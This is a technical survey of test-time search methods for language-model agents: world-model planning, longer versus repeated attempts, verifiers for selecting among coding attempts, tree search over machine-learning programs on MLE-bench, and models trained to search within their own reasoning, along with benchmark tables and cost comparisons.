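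*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to predict the results of web actions before taking them. At each step, the model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change, then scores that description as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The harness averages several scores for each action, and the agent executes the action with the highest average on the real site. It then repeats the process from the resulting page, so errors in one prediction don't carry over to the next step.

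All the versions in the table used GPT-4o. The last two rows are averages for VisualWebArena's shopping tasks.

| | One action per step, no search | Tree search on the site | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26.0% | Not possible | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | Not possible | 25.0% |
| Actions on the site | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
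| Seconds per task | 88 | 786 | 179 |

The tree search was Koh and colleagues' method. It could not run on Online-Mind2Web or Mind2Web-Live because they use real websites, which the harness can't reset. On VisualWebArena, it solved only six more tasks than WebDreamer and took more than four times as long. WebDreamer's gain on Mind2Web-Live was only five tasks, so most of the evidence for it from real websites comes from Online-Mind2Web.

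### The errors that prediction adds

WebDreamer worked best when it predicted only one action ahead. With two or three, it still beat the agent without search, but by a smaller margin. Gu and colleagues found that when the model imagined its next action, it tended to invent a helpful button that was not on the predicted page. All the imagined futures then looked reasonably successful, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

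Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, found the same pattern when they tested predictions directly. Language models were good at identifying the next state of a computer program but got rapidly worse at planning a whole procedure. To improve this, they retrieve tutorials for the software for the model to base its predictions on.

Planning with bad predictions can work worse than not planning at all. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared several ways of planning in a small simulated world. A simple rule with no planning scored 5.0, and random actions scored 3.8. Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0 and took 86 seconds per episode. Wrong predictions did not cause all of these failures, because the harness could not read some replies as a state and treated them as no change. Looking three steps ahead with a synthesised program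 that imitates the world scored 7.5, the same as planning with the real rules, and took 0.03 seconds. Where code can describe the environment, using a program as the world model avoids both the errors and most of the computing time.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the predictions. When Gu and colleagues removed them and had the model score the proposed actions directly, most of the gain disappeared, which suggests that the predictions mattered. But *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites two studies that trained world models on mismatched or meaningless targets and kept much of the improvement. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the evaluator more text about each candidate, whether or not the text is accurate. The same paper cites evidence that true outcomes help agents choose much better actions, while noisy predictions can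 make their choices worse. Accuracy on the details that affect the decision also seems to matter far more than overall accuracy. For example, a prediction can be wrong about a page's layout without harm if it is right about whether an order goes through.

Other people also make prediction harder. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had agents test plans in a simulation run by a language model, then replayed them in the real game engine. When the other players' actions were unknown, the plans succeeded more often in the simulation than in the game. In the strategy game Diplomacy, the predicted benefit of choosing among candidate actions grew with the number of candidates, but the real benefit did not. This over-optimisation affects any imperfect evaluator, and here the error comes from the world model.

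Even an accurate simulator helps only if the agent uses it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports on agents that could choose at each step between acting and consulting a world model. Many rarely consulted it, even when it would have helped, and larger or more capable models consulted it even less. Agents that did consult it sometimes ignored the prediction or followed it too rigidly. In WebDreamer and Reasoning via Planning, the harness runs the simulation whether or not the model would have chosen to.

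## Search over complete attempts

A harness that searches over actions has to assess unfinished work and often has to restore an earlier state. Searching over complete attempts avoids both. Each attempt runs to its end in its own copy of the environment, and the evaluator assesses a finished patch, answer or program. The drawback is that every attempt uses the compute of a full run, even if it went wrong at the first step.

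*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways of using extra computation at the level of complete attempts. The agent can continue one attempt for longer, often called sequential scaling, but it can then recover from an early mistake only by revising its own work. Alternatively, the harness can sample several independent attempts and compare them once all have finished, which is often called parallel scaling. A harness can also combine the two in a tree where every node is a complete solution. It can then revise any earlier solution, abandon it or start afresh, and it always has a complete solution to submit.

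### A longer attempt or more attempts

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of scaling on the same tasks. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use in settings such as customer service. The agent gets the same 301 tools for every task and has to work out which ones are relevant, whereas most benchmarks provide only the tools it needs. All ten models did worse on average than they did with the usual tools. GPT-5 fell from 60.9% to 47.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.4% to 45.0%.

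The scaling experiments used five of the ten models, all from 2025: two DeepSeek models, two Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To lengthen an attempt, the harness intervened whenever the agent tried to finish, replacing that action with an instruction to keep working, until the context reached a set length. The table gives the five models' average score at each length.

| Context length | 64,000 tokens | 80,000 | 96,000 | 112,000 | 128,000 |
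|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Coding | 13.9% | 16.2% | 19.5% | 17.5% | 15.3% |
| Tool use | 45.3% | 41.3% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 36.5% |

As attempts got longer, average scores rose on search tasks, rose and then fell on coding, and fell almost from the start on tool use. On the reasoning tasks, which Li and colleagues tested at 128,000 to 192,000 tokens, the average stayed between 36% and 41% with no clear trend. Individual models' scores changed much more than the averages. On search, Qwen3-235B rose from 5.1% at the shortest length to 20.1% at 112,000 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 20.6% at 64,000 to 5.5% at 96,000.

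Li and colleagues define a *scaling plateau* to mark where the gains end. For each step from one context length to the next, they calculate a lower bound on the improvement:

C = d̄ − z · σ · √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here d̄ is the average change in success across the tasks, σ is its standard error, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The last factor corrects for testing n tasks out of a benchmark of N. The plateau is the length reached by the last step with C above zero, or the shortest length tested if no step qualifies. For Qwen3-235B on search, the success rates were 5.1%, 12.6%, 14.6%, 20.1% and 18.1%, and C was positive for every step but the last, so the plateau is 112,000 tokens.

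This definition looks for the last significant gain, so it can count a recovery from a dip as progress. DeepSeek-V3.2's coding score fell from 15.4% to 9.2% and then rose to 21.5%, so about half of the rise only made up for the earlier drop. The error estimates may also be too small. Qwen3-235B's second step, from 12.6% to 14.6%, is a gain of about four tasks. It could pass the significance test only if at most one task went from solved to unsolved, yet Li and colleagues also report that individual tasks flip back and forth between lengths.

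They suggest two reasons for the declines. A long history may interfere with reasoning that was correct earlier, and some of the movement is luck because each length was a fresh run. Better ways of continuing raised the scores but did not remove the declines. When GPT-5 checked the work and the agent revised it, Gemini 2.5 Flash's tool-use score still fell from 50.4% at 64,000 tokens to 38.7% at 144,000, compared with a fall from 48.9% to 30.3% without the checks. The harness made the agents continue after they had decided they were finished, so the results are a warning against forcing more work and are weaker evidence about agents that choose when to stop.

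### The verification gap

For parallel scaling, the same five models made up to four independent attempts at each task. To choose one, the model compared two attempts, then compared the better one with the next, and so on. On search and reasoning tasks, the harness also used a majority vote, in which a model grouped answers with the same meaning.

| Average of five models | One attempt | Four attempts, chosen by comparison | Four attempts, majority vote | Four attempts, oracle selection |
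|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 29.7% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | – | 30.0% |
| Reasoning | 38.0% | 42.7% | 50.1% | 58.7% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | – | 66.4% |

The verification gap, the difference in score between oracle selection and selection by comparison, was about 5 points for search and coding, 16 for reasoning and 14 for tool use. On tool use, at least one of four attempts succeeded far more often than a single attempt did, but the attempts the models chose did no better than one attempt alone. The table leaves out voting results for coding and tool use because the votes relied on the benchmark's own results, which an agent can't see while working.

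Voting beat comparison by 7 points on reasoning tasks. Answers to these tasks are short and easy to match, whereas comparison requires the model to read two long trajectories and find the flaw in one. In a further test with two models and up to 16 attempts, voting stayed ahead, although it levelled off while comparison kept improving from a lower starting point.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as an outside judge and found that it did worse than models judging their own attempts. They suggest that a model finds its own way of working easier to assess. But the test counted only how many of the correct attempts a judge approved, so a judge that approved everything would have scored perfectly. GPT-5 may have scored lower only because it was stricter.

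The study does not compare the two kinds of scaling at equal cost. For the two models with comparable figures, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next, four attempts cost about four times as much as one. Longer attempts cost more than their length suggests, because the model rereads the whole history at every turn. If the tool descriptions take 42,000 tokens and every turn adds an equal amount of text, an agent that continues to 128,000 tokens reads about six times as much as one that stops at 64,000. Discounts for cached text would reduce the difference in cost. By this rough estimate, doubling the context cost at least as much as making four attempts and helped less in every domain where the two can be compared.

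### Choosing among coding attempts

Choosing among attempts is easier in programming, where the harness can run the code and every attempt ends in a patch of the same form. Three papers from 2026 measure how well this works. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* improves the judge. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes judging more efficient. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing among whole attempts with choosing at each step.

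| Experiment | Attempts | One attempt | Chosen attempt | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Three models on SWE-bench Verified, one attempt each | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| DeepSWE on SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 42.2% | 60.1% | No figure |
| SWE-TRACE-30B on SWE-bench Verified | About 5 or 6 | 63.5% | 69.9% | No figure |

The first two rows come from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, in which a judge scores each attempt on a 20-level scale. The method averages all the levels, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, whereas an ordinary harness would keep only the level the judge writes. As a result, two attempts almost never tie. In one example, both attempts made a slow database query faster, but only one had checked that the new query returned the same results as the original. A judge on a five-level scale rated the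 two equal in 88 of 100 trials. Averaging over the same five levels put the correct attempt ahead in 69 trials, and averaging over 20 levels raised this to 77.

The harness also repeats each judgement eight times and scores separately whether the attempt met the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs contain errors. Each change improved the judge's accuracy on pairs of attempts by only a few points, to about 78%.

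By choosing among complete attempts, the harness recovered 3.4 of the 9 points available on Terminal-Bench V2, or about three more tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, it recovered 2.1 of 8.3 points. The fairer baseline there is Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, which scored 76.8% alone. Running two more models and a judge improved on that score by 1.4 points, or seven bugs out of 500.

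Judging takes a lot of computation too. Eight repeats of three questions make 24 calls for each comparison, so comparing all ten pairs of five attempts would take 240 calls, each of which reads two whole trajectories. For larger pools, the harness first compares each attempt with two others, then compares every attempt with the k leaders, which takes

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

comparisons for N attempts. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this is 74 comparisons instead of 190. With five attempts it saves almost nothing.

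#### When choosing costs more than trying

DeepSWE, an open 32-billion-parameter model, shows the largest gain in the table, partly because it was much weaker. SWE-TRACE lists 42.2% for one attempt. With 16 attempts and its developers' selection process, DeepSWE reaches about 59%. A scoring model first rates all 16 trajectories and keeps half. The harness then runs the project's existing tests and some newly written ones, and the scoring model's ratings decide among the trajectories that remain.

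Generating the 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per bug, and choosing among them took about 1,050,000, enough to generate about 20 more attempts.

Most of that expense is in the first scoring, since the judge has to read every trajectory again. LatentSift avoids the rereading by using hidden states, the internal numbers that the model had already computed while it wrote each attempt. The harness stores such states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at training tasks. For each step of a new attempt, it measures the distance to the nearest stored state of each kind:

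margin = distance to the nearest failure − distance to the nearest success

A positive margin means the step looks more like past successes. The harness averages the margins separately for the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the results it received, giving later steps more weight. It then scores each attempt by averaging its lowest rank on these three averages with its rank from a small trained scorer. The top half of the attempts go on to the tests.

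With this change, choosing took 392,000 tokens per bug instead of 1,035,000, and the success rate was 60.1% instead of 59.3%. Including generation, total tokens fell by about a third. Two other agents had similar results, using about half the tokens for choosing, with equal or slightly higher success.

Filtering turned out to be easy. When at least one of the 16 patches was correct, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7% of the time and the original judge 97.4%, but discarding half the attempts at random still kept one 93.2% of the time. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps also did well, with 58.4% success for DeepSWE. For another agent, R2EGym, it was about as good as either method, with 47.6% success compared with 47.7% for LatentSift and 46.6% for the original judge. LatentSift needs access to the model's internal states, so it works only with models whose weights the user can run.

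#### Whole attempts against single steps

SWE-TRACE uses a trained evaluator to prune candidate actions before the harness executes them. For each bug, a model writes a checklist, without knowing the solution, of which files the fix probably involves, what kind of change it needs, and how many steps are reasonable. The evaluator then scores each proposed action by how promising the attempt would look with that action added.

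| SWE-TRACE-30B | Bugs fixed | Minutes per bug | Commands executed per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Several whole attempts, one chosen | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| Candidate actions pruned at each step | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

Both kinds of search helped the 30-billion-parameter model, and the 1.3-point difference between them is only six or seven bugs. Pruning had a clearer advantage in speed, taking little more than half the time and a third of the commands, because it dropped bad attempts early, whereas the harness has to run every attempt to its end. With a 4-billion-parameter model, all three methods scored within 2 points of each other. The table doesn't include the tokens used to propose and score the extra actions, so it doesn't show the total compute. In the SWE-Verifier experiments, too, checking a few steps did as well as choosing among three finished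 attempts and used much less compute.

### Trees of programs

In some tasks, every attempt can be given a usable score. In a machine learning competition, the agent writes a program that trains a model, then measures that model on validation data, which are examples set aside from training. Attempts to speed up code or fit a scientific simulation to measurements can be scored in the same way. The harness can keep improving the best program for as long as it has time, without needing a judge to estimate quality.

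AIDE, a system that Jiang and colleagues described in 2025, treats this as a tree search. Each node is a complete program with its validation score, and each branch is a change that the language model made to it. AIDE first has the model draft several different programs. After that, it repeatedly picks a program that crashed and asks for a fix, or picks the one with the best score and asks for an improvement. The model sees the chosen program and a short summary of earlier results instead of the whole history. The general procedure is:

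```
program_tree(task, budget):
    nodes = []
    while budget remains:
        parent = choose(nodes)        # an earlier program, or nothing
        program = the model revises parent, or writes a new program
        score = result of running program on validation data
        add (program, score, parent) to nodes
    return the program with the best score
```

Different searches correspond to different rules for `choose`.

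| Rule | Where the next program starts |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Always from nothing |
| Chain | From the latest program |
| Greedy | From the program with the best validation score |
| UCB1 | From the program with the highest sum of its score and a bonus for few visits |
| Adaptive branching | From nothing, or from an earlier program, depending on which looks more likely to score well |

*Wider or Deeper?*, published by researchers at Sakana AI in 2025, describes adaptive branching. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search fixes the number of branches per node in advance. With adaptive branching, the harness decides at every node whether to go wider, by asking for a new solution, or deeper, by revising one it already has. It estimates a probability distribution for the score each option would produce, draws one random value from each distribution, and follows the option with the highest draw. An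 uncertain option therefore gets some tries even if its average score is low.

Suppose the agent has written three programs with scores of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.59. A new program would probably score about the same, so the search will tend to revise one of the three. If the scores were 0.40, 0.75 and 0.55, a new program would have a fair chance of scoring much higher, and the search would try new programs more often.

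Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, study the same choice for a fixed number of samples. Their search writes several beginnings of an answer, completes each one a few times, and fits a normal distribution to the upper end of each beginning's scores. The expected best score from N completions is then

V = μ + σ · E(N)

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the fitted distribution, and E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. The search spends the rest of the budget on the beginning with the highest V. For example, a beginning with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1 is better for a single completion than one with a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2. With 100 completions, E(N) is about 2.5, and the expected best scores are 0.75 and 0.90, so the second beginning is much better.

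With the same number of samples, this search reached higher scores than best-of-n. However, the scores came from reward models on reasoning problems, and a search that favors beginnings with a wide spread of scores will also favor those that the evaluator scores erratically.

### Tree, greedy and independent search on equal time

MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The benchmark grades each submission on hidden test data and compares it with the human leaderboard, so an agent can earn the equivalent of a medal. Results from different systems are hard to compare because the systems usually use different models and hardware.

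Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, removed those differences by giving every method the open model GLM 5.2 and 24 hours on one graphics processor. Each node in their tree is a whole coding agent session of up to six hours. The agent explores the data, writes and runs code, and leaves a submission and notes on its solution. They compared chain, greedy, UCB1 and best-of-n on 29 competitions.

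The choice of search rule made very little difference. The largest gap was between UCB1 and best-of-n. On average, the share of human entries beaten was 2.7 percentage points higher for UCB1 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +6.6), so even that gap could be due to chance. Best-of-n did well early and then slowed, which suggests that some competitions require improving earlier attempts instead of starting over.

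Other comparisons mostly agree. *FML-bench* (2026) tested six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks. A simple greedy agent, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, matched a tree-search agent, and both did far better than the other four. *ScienceFlow* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary algorithms added little when they used AIDE's prompts for drafting, fixing and improving programs. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues that found gains from designing the search rule and the prompts together. The model's work at each node seems to matter more than the rule for choosing the node.

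Brilliantov and colleagues found that the environment mattered far more than any search rule. In one test, the model either wrote a complete program in a single reply, with a chance to correct it after a crash, or worked as a coding agent that could inspect the data and run commands. Working as an agent had the largest effect they measured, and it helped even the weaker models.

The simplest agent, Malena, has no outer search. It runs as one session for the full 24 hours and gets a short prompt to continue whenever it stops. It won medals significantly more often than agents using any of the four search rules, although its average leaderboard position was no better than that of greedy or UCB1. In General AgentBench, by contrast, forcing an agent to continue often made it worse. That study used older models. A competition also gives the agent a new score after every change, so it has more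 to work from than its own earlier reasoning, and it can keep its best submission while it tries others.

### When validation scores mislead

The agent never sees the hidden test data, so it has to choose its final submission by validation score. As with any imperfect evaluator, the winning score depends more on luck as the agent compares more programs. Suppose a program correctly classifies 80% of 2,000 validation images. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. If the agent writes 50 equally good programs whose errors are independent, the highest score will overstate that program's accuracy by about 2 points. The real effect is smaller because the errors of programs tested on the same images are partly correlated, but 2 points can separate a medal from the middle of the leaderboard.

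This kind of noise only makes the search choose somewhat randomly among good programs. Mistakes in the validation itself do more harm. If a program accidentally trains on some of its validation examples, its score will be far too high, so the search will select it and may spend hours refining it. A longer search is more likely to find such a program, just as best-of-n with a larger n is more likely to pick a flawed patch that the evaluator overrates.

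Scores from separate attempts may also not be comparable, because each attempt may divide the data differently or calculate the score in its own way. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the verification gap as the difference in leaderboard position between the submission with the best validation score and the one with the best hidden score. Best-of-n had the largest gap among the four search rules, at 6.8 percentage points, while Malena's was 1.9. They think Malena's gap was small because a single session keeps using the same validation code.

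A test of several agents working together on 14 competitions shows how much the choice can cost.

| Set-up, all with 24 hours on the same machine | Medals, chosen by validation score | Medals, oracle selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% | 4.7 points |
| One session that can delegate work to other agents | 45.2% | 47.0% | 1.8 points |
| Three separate sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% | 8.3 points |
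| Three sessions that can send each other messages | 33.3% | 53.0% | 19.7 points |

Three sessions produced no more medal-winning submissions than one, probably in part because they shared a processor. They were also worse at identifying which submissions would win medals. With only 14 competitions, most confidence intervals are 13 to 20 points wide, so only the drop for sessions that exchanged messages is clearly larger than the noise.

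A harness can reduce these errors by using the same data split and scoring program for all attempts. It can also hold back a second validation set and use it only to compare the last few candidates, so that the final comparison uses examples the search has not already exploited. This leaves less data for training, which matters in competitions with small datasets.

### Dedicated search systems and their cost

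Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published systems, again giving each system the same model, processor and time. MLEvolve, the closest of the four to AIDE, searches over programs that the model writes in single replies and can combine programs from different branches. AiScientist, Arbor and ScienceFlow coordinate several agent sessions. With GLM 5.2 on 30 competitions, Malena won a medal in 62.5%, and the best of the other systems won one in 47.1%. No system had a significantly higher medal rate than Malena with any model in the study.

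With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model in this comparison, MLEvolve had the higher average, although the confidence intervals overlapped. This fits the idea that an outer search makes up for abilities a model lacks. The results were closer on NatureBench, a set of 40 open research problems. The table gives the share of problems on which each system's best run beat the published state of the art. It uses oracle selection, so it doesn't show how often the systems would have submitted those runs.

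| Model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

Malena costs more than AiScientist for the same running time. Its model calls cost about $12 per run with GLM 5.2, compared with about $2 for AiScientist, because a single session builds up a much longer history to reread. But 24 hours on the processor cost between $24 and $85, so Malena's total was only 12% to 39% higher. On tasks where most of the money goes on tokens, the same sixfold difference would make Malena much more expensive overall.

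Malena's developers may have tuned it more carefully than the systems they compared it with, although they fixed bugs in those systems and tried several configurations. Some models' training data may also have included solutions to these public competitions.

The records of Malena's runs suggest that an outer search added so little because the agent was already exploring alternatives and dropping weak ones inside a single trajectory. It usually built one general program, then tried many changes to it, reusing its trained models, data-loading code and validation split. It tried unusual techniques about as often as MLEvolve did, and towards the end it concentrated on combining its best models.

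## Models trained to do their own search

A model can carry out a whole search inside a single chain of thought by writing down its steps, its judgements of them and its decisions to go back.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example from Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from puzzle to puzzle. The numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and the target is 10. Written out in order, a depth-first search looks roughly like this:

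```
2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
    3 + 10 = 13, not the target
    10 − 3 = 7, not the target
back to 2, 3, 5
2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
    5 + 6 = 11, not the target
    6 − 5 = 1, not the target
back to 2, 3, 5
2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
    5 + 5 = 10, solved
```

Here the model writes out the search steps that the harness runs in Tree of Thoughts. Each equation opens a new state, each comparison with the target evaluates a state, and each "back to" line backtracks. The harness draws only one sample, so the search is part of the base policy, whereas an external tree changes only the effective action distribution.

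### Learning from written-out searches

Most text records the results of people's thinking and leaves out the wrong turns. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a model learns more from seeing the wrong turns too. They wrote programs that searched for solutions to 500,000 Countdown problems using 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, and trained a small model from scratch on the full record of each search. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. They trained a second model of the same size on only the correct steps for all 500,000 problems.

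The model trained on full searches had seen far fewer correct solutions than the model trained on correct steps, but it solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7%. Gandhi and colleagues then had the search model generate its own searches and trained it on the successful ones. Three rounds of this added about 5 percentage points. The model then solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, so it was doing more than copying them.

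The comparison favours the search model in one respect, because it could try many solutions in one long reply while the other model got a single try. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The backtracking model wrote one long search, and the direct model, trained only on correct solutions, wrote many short answers. A program checked the answers, so this best-of-n approach had a perfect evaluator.

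The backtracking model did better than the direct model on Sudoku but worse on Countdown. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search tree. A Countdown solution takes three steps, and the direct model usually found one within ten attempts. Their Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells, so an independent attempt had to fill all of them without a mistake, while a search could correct a wrong entry and keep the rest.

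The backtracking model also did badly on Countdown because it had learned the inefficient search methods of the program that generated its training data. When Qin and colleagues left one step out of each written search, so that the model had to work it out without writing it down, its performance about matched the direct model's. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only results, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the program it had originally imitated.

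### Reasoning models

Reasoning models apply the same idea to general problems, and most of them learn to search without training on example searches written by a program. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a method in which the model answers the same question several times and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. Training doesn't reward backtracking directly, but the model learned to check its steps and to try another approach when the first one failed, because answers that did this were correct more often.

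On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.2% of the problems, while R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and had only this kind of reinforcement learning, solved 77.9%. The finished R1 also adjusted the length of its search to the difficulty of the problem. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

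Sampling an ordinary model many times did not produce similar results. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that independent samples fall short because they cannot build on each other. Part of the difference must also come from the training, which changed much more than the model's willingness to backtrack.

### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

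Before settling on this method, DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaZero, which improves by training on the results of its own tree search. The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps guided by a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. The improved models were then supposed to run a better search, and the cycle would repeat.

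*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why its attempt at tree search failed. Text has no short list of legal moves, so the researchers capped the number of continuations at each node, and the search then got stuck on mediocre lines of reasoning. They also could not train a value model accurate enough for the language model to keep improving over repeated rounds of training.

They abandoned tree search for training, but they still think it can help a finished model at run time if paired with a good value model. They also say that their failure doesn't prove that training with tree search is impossible. They published no scores for the attempt, so it is hard to tell how far it got. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoided both problems because it needs only a check of the final answer.

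### What a written search lacks

| | External tree | Search within one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What picks the next branch | The harness, by a fixed rule | The model, as it writes |
| Abandoned branches | Absent from the prompts for other branches | Stay in the context |
| Breadth and pruning | Settings, such as five states per level | No setting; they vary with the problem |
| How later findings affect the first step | The harness passes scores back up the tree | Only through the model's use of its own text |
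| When the search ends | At a score threshold or budget limit | When the model writes an answer or runs out of room |

As in any single long attempt, the model can recover from an early mistake only by revising its own work. Long searches also take more computation per token, because the model attends to all the earlier text for every new token. One chain of 16,000 tokens therefore takes more computation than four chains of 4,000.

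This flexibility helps when the model judges well, since it can write one line about a hopeless branch and two pages about a promising one. But the harness can't make the model explore anything or use what it finds. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row. GPT-5 read 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and listed every move and reply considered in each one.

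Models that searched more won more games. gpt-oss-120b also wrote larger search trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. The gain came from considering more first moves. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference after controlling for the number of first moves. The models looked at most 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, while earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead.

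Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the extracted tree. One formula scored the positions at the ends of the tree and passed the scores back, as a game-playing program would. Another scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow formula predicted moves better for every model. It alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree formula alone was right on 512. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning supported the same conclusion. In an external tree, the harness's arithmetic carries a bad result at depth four back to the first move, whereas a model searching in its chain of thought can write down the bad result and play the move anyway. The study covered one small game, and the models whose full reasoning was available were all open ones, so it doesn't establish how the strongest models plan.

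### The Game of 24 without a tree

Reasoning models made the 2023 comparison between a tree and a plain chain of thought outdated, but they did not immediately make the puzzle trivial. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found that in January 2025 OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of puzzles and 27% of a harder set. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) later tested three newer models.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set | Average |
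|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% | 76% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 32% | 47% |

These puzzles were different from the ones on which GPT-4 scored 74% with a tree, so the figures are not directly comparable. They still show that by 2025 a model could do most of what the tree did in a single reply. o1 rarely miscalculated, but it often stopped and wrongly declared that a puzzle had no solution. A model that stops early has no record of what it missed. Much stronger models have appeared since.

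### Longer thinking or more attempts

Extra search can still help a reasoning model. A majority vote raised *DeepSeek-R1*'s score on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90% of the problems. The competition has only 30 problems, so the vote gained about two, and a perfect verifier would have gained one more. The DeepSeek team suggests that tree search could improve long reasoning in the same way, but did not test it.

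A fairer test gives one long chain and several shorter ones the same number of tokens. The results depend on the task.

| Source | Task | Better at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) | Mathematics, three reasoning models | Several chains |
| *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) | AIME 2025, three reasoning models | Several chains with a vote |
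| *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) | Competitive programming | Repeated refinement |
| *The Sequential Edge* (2025) | Graduate-level science questions, a model without reasoning training | Repeated refinement |
| *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) | Long series of simple steps | A chain of thought |

In its mathematics tests, *Does Thinking More always Help?* lengthened chains by making models continue after they had tried to stop, and accuracy sometimes fell. With 16,000 tokens, several separate chains were about 22% more accurate than one extended chain.

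Programs are harder to vote on than short numerical answers, but easier to improve. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, refining one solution scored about 0.49 with 160,000 tokens, compared with 0.45 for independent solutions. Refinement eventually stopped helping, and the best results came from running several refined attempts in parallel, with up to 7.6 million tokens. Independent attempts can run at the same time, so they finish sooner.

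The last row of the table is closest to an agent's work because each step depends on the one before. A model without reasoning took a vote at every turn, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would have. Voting improved its results slightly, but they remained far below those with a chain of thought.

All five experiments compare complete answers or votes on them, so they don't test a tree of partial steps. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that the value of such a tree depends on how much a model's samples vary. A model whose samples are similar can gain from a tree with a weak evaluator, because refining a typical answer is worthwhile. A model whose samples vary widely needs a strong evaluator, such as a trained process reward model, to tell good branches from bad ones.

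### When more reasoning makes an agent worse

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Reasoning takes time, context and sometimes a limited number of steps, all of which an agent could otherwise use to act.

In *LOLPlay* (2026), agents play the video game League of Legends in real time, so the game continues while they respond. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, and its response time more than doubled between low and high. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 2, 1 and 0 at the same settings. The counts are small, but none of the three models tested completed more tasks at a higher effort setting.

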